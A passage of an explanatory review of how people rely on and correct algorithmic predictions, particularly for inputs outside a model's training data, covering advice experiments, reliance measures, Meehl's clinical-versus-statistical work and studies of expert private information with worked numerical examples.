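# Human reliance on algorithmic predictions for inputs outside the training data

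## The decision, the unfamiliar input and what counts as a good correction

People often see a computer's prediction before they make a decision. A retail planner may receive a demand forecast, a doctor a suggested diagnosis, and a judge a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The person can accept, adjust or reject the prediction, and remains responsible for the final decision. The algorithm that makes the prediction has learned from past examples, called its training data. It can be very accurate on new cases of the same kind, sometimes more accurate than the person. It is more likely to err on cases unlike its training data, and human corrections could help most in those cases.

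Much of the argument for keeping people in charge rests on the hope that they will catch these errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that researchers and policymakers have described humans as the "last line of defense" when an algorithm fails. Testing whether people catch the errors requires a standard for a good correction, and researchers have not agreed on one.

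### The advice experiment

The usual experiment comes from psychological research on how people use advice from other people. In this arrangement, called a judge–advisor system, an advisor makes a recommendation and a judge decides what to do with it. When the advisor is an algorithm, the participant sees a case, for example a house with its floor area, location and age, and writes down a price. The participant then sees the algorithm's price and gives a final price, which may repeat the first one, match the algorithm's or differ from both. After twenty or so trials, the researcher can compare the first answer, the advice and the final answer for each house with its sale price.

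If a participant ends up agreeing with the algorithm, the advice may have changed their mind, or they may have held that view all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that nobody can tell which happened without a record of the participant's first answer, given before seeing the advice. They add that it matters ethically whether the advice led a competent person into a mistake or the person would have made the same mistake alone.

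In a common variant, the algorithm's answer comes first or appears together with the case, and the participant answers only once. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this concurrent design because many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the algorithm's answer appears, and because people who have written down a first answer may stay too close to it. Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders in an experiment on the risk of re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) later reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best attainable scores differed between the two orders, which makes the raw comparison hard to interpret.

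Even so, the two-step design is the most common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people use algorithmic advice. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice in 20 of the studies, and four studies used the concurrent design, so some used both designs.

All of these experiments measure reliance, meaning how far a person's final answer follows the algorithm's. This behaviour is distinct from trust, which is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank advisor but follows the advice anyway because it still seems the best option.

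### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A model that predicts house prices from floor area might have learned only from sales of small homes, between 40 and 120 square metres. For that model, a flat of 85 square metres is an in-distribution input, because it resembles the training data, while a house of 160 square metres is an out-of-distribution input. Some studies call these inliers and outliers. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a study of how people adjust an algorithm's predictions, adds "fringeliers" for cases just outside the training range, which here might include a home of 125 square metres.

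Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a model change but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines this formally. The training inputs x come from one distribution, P_train(x), and the later inputs from another, P_OOD(x), while the outcome y follows the same conditional distribution P(y | x) throughout. For example, a model trained only on the prices of smaller houses may be given a house of 160 square metres, which would have sold for the same price in the training period as it does now.

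The relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), can also change. Suppose that a new railway station opens and every home in town gains 40,000 euros in value. The model will undervalue the next flat of 85 square metres, even though it looks just like the flats in the training data. With covariate shift, anyone who knows the training range can see that 160 square metres lies outside it, but the floor area doesn't reveal the station's effect on prices, so the person has to learn about it from another source.

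Even when the input shows that a case is unfamiliar, the signs can be hard to spot. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, describe a medical model whose training patients are between 25 and 60 years old. A patient of 70 is plainly outside that range. But if the Hispanic patients in the data are all between 30 and 40, a Hispanic patient of 50 is outside the training data too, and a doctor reading the file would have little chance of noticing, because neither the age nor the ethnicity is unusual on its own. Yousefzadeh and Cao treat each training case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. By their definition, the model extrapolates whenever it handles a case outside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the points. In one dataset with 23 features and more than a million cases, they found that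 a considerable share of new cases still required extrapolation.

Yousefzadeh and Cao distinguish lying outside the hull from being out-of-distribution. A case can lie slightly outside the hull and still be of a familiar kind. A case can also be unfamiliar despite lying inside the hull, such as a mid-sized home when the model learned only from studio flats and homes of 120 square metres.

### Why models err outside their range

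A fitted line fails in the simplest way. Suppose that the house-price model has arrived at

predicted price = 50 + 3 × floor area

in thousands of euros, and that this matches the typical price of every home up to 120 square metres. Larger houses in the town tend to come with land, and above 120 square metres each extra square metre adds 3.45 instead of 3. For a house of 160 square metres the line gives 530, and the typical price is 548. At 200 square metres the line falls short by 36, and at 125 by little more than 2. More sales of small homes would not have helped. A straight line and a line that bends at 120 fit those sales equally well, so nothing in them could favour one over the other.

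Neural networks, the flexible models behind image recognition and language systems, can fail differently. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then gave them less and less familiar inputs, such as noisy photographs, or sketches in place of photographs. The predictions drifted towards a constant, which was often close to the single answer that would do best on the training data if the input were hidden. That answer is the overall class frequencies for a classifier and the average outcome for a model that minimises squared error. These results go against the widespread belief that neural networks behave erratically, and with great confidence, on strange inputs.

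Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training shapes the network's weights around patterns typical of the training data. An unfamiliar input overlaps less with those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the terms that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the combined effect of those terms was close to the best constant answer.

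The tendency did not hold for adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to fool a network, and Kang and colleagues concede that they cannot yet say precisely when it will occur. They also limit the claim to inputs with very many dimensions, such as images, so a network that predicts house prices from five features may behave differently.

A drift towards a constant is harder to correct than a straight line. The line is too low for every large house, so the correction is always upward. But suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs, the average age in its training data is 40, and blurred pictures pull its estimates towards 40. The right correction is then upward for a visibly old face and downward for a child's. Someone who had learned only that the network's estimates are too low for blurred pictures would raise the estimates for children and make them worse.

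### The best adjustment

An adjustment is the person's final prediction minus the algorithm's. The best adjustment is the expected outcome, given all that the person could know, minus the algorithm's prediction:

best adjustment = E[outcome | input, private information] − algorithm's prediction

Private information is anything predictive that the person knows and the algorithm does not use. Suppose an estate agent knows that every home in the current batch has new heating. The model has no field for heating, and buyers value new heating at 2 (thousand euros, as before). For a flat of 100 square metres, the model predicts 350 and the expected price is 352, so the best adjustment is +2. For the house of 160 square metres, the best adjustment is +20, of which 2 is for the heating and 18 is for the bend in the price curve.

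An agent who always adds 11 adds 9 too much for the flat and 9 too little for the house. If the two kinds of home are equally common, the correct adjustments of 2 and 20 also average 11, so a researcher who looked only at averages would find no bias.

The expected squared error of a final answer is the unavoidable variance of prices around their expectation plus the squared distance between the actual and the best adjustment. Always adding 11 misses the best adjustment by 9 on every home, which adds 81 to the squared error. Leaving the model alone adds 4 on the flats and 400 on the large houses, or 202 on average if the two are equally common. The constant correction is therefore better on average than no correction, but much worse than the best adjustment for each kind of home, which would add nothing. If nine homes in ten are familiar flats, the constant with the lowest expected squared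 error is 3.8, and an agent who uses it is off by 1.8 on the flats and by 16.2 on the rare large houses. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that people adjust too similarly across familiar and unfamiliar cases.

The definition uses the expected outcome because a single outcome can mislead. A house with an expected price of 550 may sell for 525 after a bad survey, which makes an agent who kept the model's prediction of 530 seem more accurate than one who added 20. Over many such sales, adding 20 is more accurate on average. Researchers can design a laboratory task so that they know the expected outcome, and *Warnings and Endorsements* scores its participants by how far their answers are from it, but outside the laboratory someone has to estimate it.

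The phrase "all that the person could know" also matters in the definition. An agent who doesn't know that the model was trained on small homes or how land affects prices has no grounds for adding 18, so the missing 18 reflects a lack of information. An agent who knows both facts and still adds only 2 has failed to use that information, which is the failure the experiments test for.

### Weight on advice

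With a first answer on record, researchers can also express reliance as a proportion:

weight on advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

A participant who starts at 100, sees advice of 140 and finishes at 130 has moved 30 of the 40 units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The same trial has an adjustment of −10, because 130 is 10 below the algorithm's figure. When the answers are categories, there is no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people change their first answer to the algorithm's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure as "switch fraction".

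The best final answer can lie outside the range between the agent's first guess and the model's prediction, so the best weight on the model's prediction can be below 0 or above 1. Suppose that the agent's first guess for the large house is 500, the model's prediction is 530 and the expected price is 550. To reach 550, the agent would need a weight of 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.67. A sensible person could well give that answer, because the model's prediction suggests that the first guess was low and the agent also knows that the model undervalues large houses. In the trial with answers of 100 and 140, an expected outcome of 90 would require a weight of −0.25. Such cases are likely to arise with unfamiliar inputs, since a person and a model that have both seen only small homes may err in the same direction.

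The ratio is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a participant who starts at 139, sees 140 and finishes at 145 gets a weight of 6. Nor does the weight show whether the participant was right to rely on the advice that much. A weight of 0.75 is excellent if the true answer is 130 but poor if it is 100. The weight should vary with what the person knows, but *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, an experiment on demand forecasts, found that people tend to use the same weight every time.

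### Four outcomes, and two people who agree equally often

When a person chooses between two options, only four outcomes are possible. They can agree with right advice, agree with wrong advice, disagree with right advice or disagree with wrong advice. Agreeing with wrong advice is over-reliance, and disagreeing with right advice is under-reliance.

Suppose an algorithm gives advice on 100 such cases. It is right on 76 of the 80 familiar cases but only 4 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. Ana follows it on all the familiar cases and contradicts it on all the unfamiliar ones. Ben also follows it 80 times, but his choices are unrelated to whether the advice is right.

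| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with right advice | 76 | 64 |
| Disagrees with right advice | 4 | 16 |
| Agrees with wrong advice | 4 | 16 |
| Disagrees with wrong advice | 16 | 4 |
| Total agreement | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final answers | 92 | 68 |

Ana and Ben each follow 80% of the advice overall, but Ana follows 95% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, while Ben follows 80% of each. Discrimination means following correct advice more often than wrong advice, whatever the overall level of reliance. To achieve it, Ana only had to recognise which inputs were unfamiliar and know that the algorithm does badly on them, without any insight into individual cases.

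Schoeffer and colleagues explain the calculation behind the last row. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person accepts right advice plus the share in which they override wrong advice. The algorithm's own accuracy is the share in which the person accepts right advice plus the share in which they override right advice. The person's contribution is the difference between the two accuracies, which equals the share of cases in which they override wrong advice minus the share in which they override right advice. Ana adds 12 correct answers to the algorithm's 80, and Ben takes 12 away. This formula can fail when there are three or more options, because a person can replace one wrong answer with another.

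### What agreement rates leave out

Ana and Ben both agree with the algorithm in 80% of cases, so a researcher cannot tell from that figure alone whether either of them over-relies on the algorithm. A change in agreement would not show this either, and neither would a change in accuracy when the algorithm is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The algorithm's advice was right in 75% of cases, and the researchers varied how much detail accompanied it. Participants' final accuracy rose from 61.8% with the least detail to 66.9% with the most.

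Participants gave more correct answers under the fullest display mostly because they agreed with the algorithm more often, not because they better distinguished right advice from wrong. They followed right advice more often than under the barest display (77.4% against 67.8%), but also wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%). The gap between the two rates was about 12 points under the barest display and about 13 under the fullest. Because the advice was right three times in four, agreeing more produced more correct answers. Across all the displays, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows that their involvement lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points compared with the algorithm alone.

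Agreement also includes answers that people would have given without the advice. A person whose final answers match the algorithm's in 90 of 100 cases may have started with 85 matches, in which case the advice added five. Mishra and colleagues showed the advice together with the car, so we cannot tell from their data how many participants would have reached the same verdict unaided.

When a study records a person's first answer and the task has two options, there are eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, and name the other four. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines correct self-reliance as keeping a right answer against wrong advice, and over-reliance as giving up a right answer for wrong advice. It defines correct AI reliance as replacing a wrong answer with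 right advice, and incorrect self-reliance as keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

Two studies can report different amounts of over-reliance from identical behaviour, depending on which convention they use. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the advice gives the same wrong answer and the person keeps it. An older convention counts this as over-reliance, because the person ended up agreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues do not count it at all. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each convention.

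### Good choices, bad luck and complementary performance

Judging reliance by outcomes can count a sensible choice as over-reliance. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case and the person 60%, it makes sense to follow the algorithm, but this will be counted as over-reliance the one time in ten that the algorithm is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the algorithm each are to be right on a given case, but not which of them is right. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the algorithm's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. People over-rely when their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's.

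Suppose a person and an algorithm disagree on 100 two-option cases, so exactly one of them is right in each. The algorithm is right in 90% of the 60 familiar cases and 20% of the 40 unfamiliar ones. Always following the algorithm gives 62 correct answers and never following it gives 38, so the baseline is the better of these, 62. The ideal is to follow the algorithm only on the familiar cases, which gives 54 + 32 = 86 correct answers. The room for improvement is therefore 24 correct answers.

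Suppose Carla follows the algorithm in exactly 60 cases, the ideal level, but picks them at random. She can expect about 52 correct answers. Guo and colleagues call such a shortfall discrimination loss, which occurs when a person relies on the algorithm often enough but in the wrong cases. Dev follows it in all the familiar cases and half of the unfamiliar ones, 80 in total. He over-relies but still gets 74 right. His shortfall of 12 is reliance loss, which comes from following the algorithm too often or too rarely overall. Dev beats the baseline, but Carla would have done better to follow the algorithm in every case.

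Guo and colleagues found something like Carla's problem in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered questions from a law school admission test with an algorithm's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations brought no benefit because participants relied on the algorithm too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, so lowering everyone's reliance would have fixed only the smaller part.

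Complementary performance means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either would alone. Participants in a study by Bansal and colleagues achieved it, though they realised only a small part of the possible gain. But Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with algorithmic help did worse, on average, than the person or the algorithm alone, whichever was better. Sometimes little gain was possible, as in Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the algorithm was so much better than the participants that even ideal choices between the two would barely have improved on always following the algorithm.

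Whether it helps to decide case by case when to rely on the algorithm depends partly on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could detect, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to follow either the person or the algorithm, whichever is better on average. The house-price model's errors on large houses are systematic, so anyone who reads the floor area can tell when to expect one. To correct the prediction, however, the person also needs a better answer.

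For numerical predictions, that answer need not be the person's own first guess. The ideal decision-maker of Guo and colleagues can only choose between the person's guess and the model's prediction. If an agent first guesses 500, the model predicts 530 and the expected price is 550, the best choice under that rule is 530. An agent who is free to adjust the prediction can add 20 and reach 550.

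## When the person knows something the algorithm does not

The estate agent who knows about the new heating can improve on the house-price model because the model has no field for heating. The best-known example of this advantage comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared the judgement of professionals with simple formulas. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home, however accurate the formula has been on other evenings.

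### Too many broken legs

Meehl also warned that people find too many such exceptions. A broken leg is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that the man won't go. Most of what an observer knows is weaker evidence, such as the man looking tired or making a lukewarm remark about the film. Suppose the formula predicts a visit on 100 evenings and is right on 85, and a broken leg or something equally decisive explains three of its 15 errors. An observer who overrides it on only those three evenings is right on 88. Another observer also overrides it on 12 other evenings because of tiredness or lukewarm remarks, and is right on two of those and wrong on ten. That observer is right on only 80 evenings, five fewer than if they had always followed the formula.

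The studies in Meehl's book gave some grounds for the warning. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of several, including one by Sarbin. In that study, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota by putting each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had the same two numbers and much more, including further test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with the men's actual grades and 0.69 with the women's. The equation's correlations were 0.45 and 0.70, which were not significantly different, so the extra information gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

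A study by Melton came closer to the modern advice experiment. Fourteen counsellors interviewed 543 students for 45 minutes or more and predicted their grades. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, although this result was only borderline significant. The weakest counsellors predicted as well as the good ones once they could use the equation.

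The extra facts may still have been useful, because people can notice useful things and then combine them badly. Meehl described skilled readers of casework files who rated specific features of each case. A crude formula combining their ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a fresh sample of 47. The same readers' own overall predictions from the same interviews were no better than chance.

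One remedy is to put the person's observations into the formula. In a 1996 article, Grove and Meehl point out that a nurse's note describing a patient as "withdrawn" can be an input like any other. They also suggest adding the kinds of facts that clinicians claim to have used when they beat the formula. This works for facts that recur. A broken leg may be too rare for anyone to have the data to work out how much it should count, and then a person has to make the correction.

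### A missing fact or missing examples

The formula has no information about the man's broken leg. Everything it does take into account about him may be ordinary, with hundreds of similar evenings in its training data, so this is not an out-of-distribution input in the sense used so far. For the house of 160 square metres, by contrast, the model has the important fact, the floor area, but no comparable sales from which to learn what such a floor area is worth.

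Let x stand for the inputs, as before, and z for the private information. In the broken-leg case, x is common in the training data, but the expected outcome given x and z is far from the expected outcome given x alone. With an out-of-distribution input, x is rare or absent in the training data, so the model's estimate of the expected outcome given x is unreliable even if the person has no private information.

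A program can flag the large house from its floor area, but it can't detect a broken leg by checking the formula's inputs. The observer has to know that the leg is broken, that the formula doesn't account for it, and that people with broken legs rarely go out.

Changing the formula's inputs can move a case from one category to the other. If someone added a field for broken legs, but nobody in the training data had a broken leg, the man would become an out-of-distribution input.

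Grove and Meehl discuss a related objection from clinicians, that a formula developed elsewhere may not apply to the patients in their own clinic. They reply that if a formula has been, say, 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies, and its accuracy drops by 10% in a new clinic, it should still be more accurate than they are. They add that clinicians who trained in one place and work in another carry a "subjective equation" in their heads, which may transfer no better than the written one. The same applies to unfamiliar inputs, since an agent who has only sold small flats is also extrapolating when pricing a large house.

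But Grove and Meehl's reply assumes that the clinician has no positive reason to think the patients are extremely different from those in the earlier studies, so it offers little guidance on patients who are. Grove and Meehl recommend that clinics tally the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred patients. The tally would reveal a formula that did badly in the new clinic as a whole, but could easily miss one that failed only on a rare type of patient.

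### Averaging two predictions

The broken leg calls for a complete override, but most private information calls for a smaller correction. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied how people make one. In their model, the outcome depends on public features, which both the person and the algorithm can use, and on private features, which only the person can use. In its simplest form:

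outcome = effect of public features + effect of private features + noise

The algorithm predicts from the public features alone. It may well handle them better than the person does, so the person's advantage lies only in the private part. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected people to ignore this division and average the two predictions instead, a habit that they call naïve advice weighting:

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

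Here w is the weight on advice from the previous section. The habit is naïve because w stays the same from case to case, whether or not the person knows anything useful.

Suppose a retail planner is forecasting demand for two products. The algorithm predicts 100 units for each, which is exactly right based on price and past sales alone. The planner knows that a local school has just put product A on its list of required equipment, which will add 40 units of demand, but has no extra information about product B. The planner is also less accurate than the algorithm at judging the effect of price and past sales, and overestimates it by 10 units for both products. With w = 0.6, the forecasts are as follows.

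| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's prediction | 100 | 100 |
| Planner's own prediction | 150 | 110 |
| Final prediction with w = 0.6 | 120 | 104 |
| Expected demand | 140 | 100 |

The planner follows the algorithm too closely on product A, where the private information matters, and departs from it without reason on product B. The best weights on the algorithm's predictions would have been 0.2 for A and 1 for B. These average 0.6, so neither error is visible in the planner's average weight.

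A little algebra shows where the errors come from. The planner's own prediction equals the algorithm's prediction plus the private effect plus the planner's error about the public features. Substituting this into the formula for the final prediction gives

adjustment = (1 − w) × (private effect + own error)

The best adjustment is the private effect. Averaging therefore discards a share w of what the planner knows and adds a share 1 − w of the planner's mistakes about price and past sales. Lowering w keeps more of the knowledge but also adds more of the mistakes.

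Choosing a different weight for every product would not always help, because the best forecast can lie outside the range between the two predictions, as it did for the large house. It is easier to add 40 to the algorithm's 100.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also models a person who has private information and may combine it imperfectly with an algorithm's recommendation. One possible mistake, named in the paper's subtitle, is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as independent. The planner's two forecasts overlap because both draw on the same price and past sales. If the shared data makes both forecasts high, their agreement is weaker evidence of high demand than it looks.

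### The forecasting experiments

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their prediction online. In their first experiment, participants practised with feedback and then forecast demand for 20 products while seeing the algorithm's predictions. The private information had a large effect on demand in the high-impact condition and a small effect in the low-impact condition. The mixed condition included products of both kinds.

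If private information matters about equally for every product, a participant can learn one weight through practice and use it throughout without losing much. In the mixed condition, private information matters for some products and not for others, so no single weight suits them all. Prediction error was 20% to 61% higher in this condition. Participants followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable, and not closely enough when it wasn't. Urging them to trust the algorithm more, or less, would have improved their forecasts for one kind of product and worsened them for the other.

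A planner who doesn't know which features the algorithm uses can't tell how much to add to its forecast. If the algorithm already uses the school's list, its forecast for product A will be 140, and adding 40 will raise it to 180, which is 40 too high. If the algorithm doesn't use the list and the planner adds nothing, the forecast will be 40 too low. Adding part of the 40 is a reasonable hedge, and it looks a lot like naïve advice weighting, so a bad habit may not explain all of this behavior.

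In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested what they call feature transparency by telling some participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a forecast. These participants' error fell by 25%. Knowing what the algorithm leaves out evidently helped them decide when to depart from its forecast, so at least part of the original error came from a lack of information.

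Describing the algorithm's training data did not significantly help. That is unsurprising in this task, because the algorithm lacked a relevant feature, not a range of examples. The planner can see from a list of features that the algorithm ignores the school, but may not see this from a description of past sales. For the house of 160 square metres, however, the list of features would look reassuring because it would include floor area, while a description of the training data would show that the largest home in it had 120 square metres. The experiment does not show whether people would make good use of that description.

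In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop participants from averaging by steering them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, much as the planner might keep the 100 and add 40 for the school. The intervention reduced prediction error by 34%. This suggests that averaging itself causes some of the error, and that asking people for an overall forecast may be a mistake if the algorithm handles the public features better.

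These participants had an easier job than Meehl's observer in one respect. The researchers had built the task so that the private features predicted demand, whereas an observer at work has to decide which of many facts matter, and may treat too many of them as broken legs. An instruction to adjust for private information could make that worse. It would also not help with a large house that has no unusual features, because the agent would have no private fact to add and would leave the model's prediction of 530 unchanged. People do adjust predictions for inputs like that, but *Warnings and Endorsements* found a similar uniformity in how they adjust, which it calls naïve adjusting.

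### Testing whether experts add anything

Researchers decide what the private information is in a laboratory experiment, but in a hospital nobody has a list of what the doctors know that is unavailable to the algorithm. Comparing average accuracy won't reveal it, because a doctor may be less accurate than the algorithm overall and still notice things that the algorithm cannot detect.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, start from a thought experiment in which two patients have identical chest X-rays and a doctor correctly says that only one has a collapsed lung. An algorithm that uses only the X-ray must give both patients the same answer, so the doctor was either lucky or used other information, perhaps seeing that one patient was struggling to breathe. If the doctor beats chance over many such pairs, luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

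An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), introduced a statistical test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks. The researchers applied it to emergency physicians and a common risk score for patients with acute bleeding in the gut. They found that the physicians used valuable information that the score lacked, even though an algorithm could outperform the physicians.

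Exact duplicates hardly ever occur in data as detailed as X-rays. The 2024 paper therefore replaces identical cases with cases that look the same to a whole class of models. Alur and colleagues call a set of cases S indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X is the input, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that, within the set, a higher prediction from any of the models says almost nothing about whether the outcome is more likely. The models may be good at telling one set from another, but they have no more to offer inside a set. The researcher then checks whether the expert's predictions still vary with the outcome there. If they do so strongly enough, the expert is contributing something that the models are not.

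Alur and colleagues also prove how much this is worth. Within each set, they fit a simple line that predicts the outcome from the expert's answer alone. The expected squared error of that line is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

4 × (covariance of expert's answer and outcome)² − 2α

Suppose that half the patients in a set are ill and that the models cannot tell the patients apart, so α is 0. Predicting a 50% chance of illness for every patient gives a squared error of 0.25. A doctor who says "ill" for half of the patients and is right 70% of the time has a covariance of 0.10 with the outcome. Predicting 70% after "ill" and 30% after "healthy" lowers the squared error to 0.21, a reduction of 0.04, which is exactly 4 × 0.10². If the doctor's answers are unrelated to the outcome, the line gives them no weight, so this method uses expert opinion only where it has been informative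 in the past.

### What the radiologists added

Alur and colleagues tried the method on atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They took eight leading models from a public competition, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and compared them with three radiologists on 500 new X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models answered "yes" for 148 of the 500 patients, so they could not distinguish among these patients and were wrong about every one who did not have the condition.

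The radiologists could tell some of these patients apart. They correctly cleared 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0% of the patients without atelectasis, but missed some of those who had it, recognising 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4%. Alur and colleagues score the radiologists and the models by a measure of correlation between answer and truth, which is zero when the answer is always the same. All three radiologists scored higher than all eight models.

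The advantage looks smaller in plain counts. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis, so answering "yes" for everyone was right 106 times. The three radiologists were right 107, 97 and 107 times. Compared with answering "yes" for everyone, a hospital that handed these patients to a radiologist would have gained one correct answer or lost nine, depending on the radiologist.

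Their answers were still informative. When the first radiologist said "no", the chance that the patient had atelectasis was about 49%, compared with 72% for the whole group. A hospital could use that difference to decide whom to examine again, even though replacing the models' "yes" with the radiologist's "no" would hardly change the number of correct diagnoses.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, just as the models did, so they must have seen something in the images that the eight models failed to use. This is not evidence of private information in Meehl's sense. An expert can pass the test either by having extra facts or by reading the shared facts in a way that no model in the class does. The test cannot distinguish between the two, and Alur and colleagues do not claim that it can. They regard the result as a lower bound, since a doctor at the bedside could also examine the patient.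 However, the correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the measured accuracy may be radiologists agreeing with one another.

In Alur and colleagues' second experiment, people had information that the algorithms lacked. People looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded, while the algorithms received only 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The researchers trained a model that was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human judges. Yet among photographs that the model scored alike, the human guesses still helped to predict who had succeeded. The model drew on a large family of simple decision trees, so picking a better tree from that family would not have made the human guesses redundant, though a more complex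 kind of model might have.

In this method, the expert gives an opinion and a formula sets its weight, much as Grove and Meehl proposed for the nurse's note. Where people make the final decision, as in the usual experiment, Alur and colleagues suggest designing the algorithm around when they tend to ignore it. If one physician always ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, the best score for that physician is the one most accurate for all other patients. A colleague who ignores it for patients over 65 would do better with a different score. Alur and colleagues show that a single score can come close to the best for both, provided fairly simple rules describe when each physician ignores it.

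These methods depend on past cases of the same kind. The formula uses earlier patients in the same group to set how much weight the radiologist's judgment gets, and Alur and colleagues state that their results do not extend to settings where the distribution of cases changes over time. An auditor could use the test to check whether estate agents know something about ordinary flats that the house-price model misses, but for the first house of 160 square metres, the auditor would have no earlier sales against which to check the agent's corrections.

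## Numerical predictions outside the training range

An estate agent selling the first house of 160 square metres has no earlier sales of that size to learn from, and may have no information that the model lacks. The agent can still know that the floor area is outside the range of the model's training data, so the prediction probably needs a larger correction than usual. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong, *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, 2025) tests whether people make that larger correction.

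They expected people to show what they call naïve adjusting behaviour, which means adjusting predictions too similarly for inliers and outliers. This resembles naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own forecast with the algorithm's at a fixed weight, but a naïve adjuster doesn't need a forecast of their own. For example, an agent might get used to adding about ten to the model's prices and do so for both small flats and large houses.

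### People who saw both kinds of case

In the first experiment, which took place online, some participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions for inliers only, some for outliers only, and some for a mixture. The final predictions of participants who saw the mixture were 143% to 176% further from the optimal ones than those of participants who saw a single kind.

For example, suppose again that the best price adjustment is +2 for a flat and +20 for a large house. Agents who see only flats add 5, and agents who see only large houses add 17, so both groups are off by 3. Agents who see equal numbers of each add 9.5 to the flats and 12.5 to the large houses, so they are off by 7.5 every time, 150% more than the other two groups.

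With an even mixture, and as long as both adjustments lie between 2 and 20, the agent's accuracy depends only on how different the two adjustments are:

average deviation = (18 − difference between the two adjustments) ÷ 2

Here 18 is the difference between the two best adjustments, so it does not reflect their overall size. An agent who adds 2 to the prediction for every home and an agent who adds 20 both deviate by 9 on average, and they can improve only by making their adjustments for the two kinds of home differ more.

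Participants who saw only outliers came much closer to the optimal predictions than those who saw a mixture, so outliers were not too difficult to correct in general. The difficulty arose when participants had to switch between a small correction and a large one. But a mixture is also harder to learn, because participants must work out two corrections with fewer cases of each, and this may explain some of the extra deviation.

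### Anchoring, inattention and hedging

Anchoring on the algorithm's prediction is an obvious rival explanation, but it can't explain why people did worse when they saw both kinds of home, or why they added too much to the flats. *Warnings and Endorsements* cites the 1974 article in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people start from a number they have been given and adjust it too little. If the algorithm's prediction were the anchor, people would adjust too little for every home. For example, agents who made only 85% of the best adjustment would add 1.7 to flats and 17 to large houses, whether they saw one kind of home or both.

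In *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI*, Balakrishnan describes asking her students to make a crossword puzzle and letting half of them use generative AI. Those who started with the AI's puzzle spent longer repairing it than the others spent working without AI, which she attributes to anchoring on the AI's flawed first attempt. But these students were stuck on a single bad answer, which could equally happen to someone who saw only outliers.

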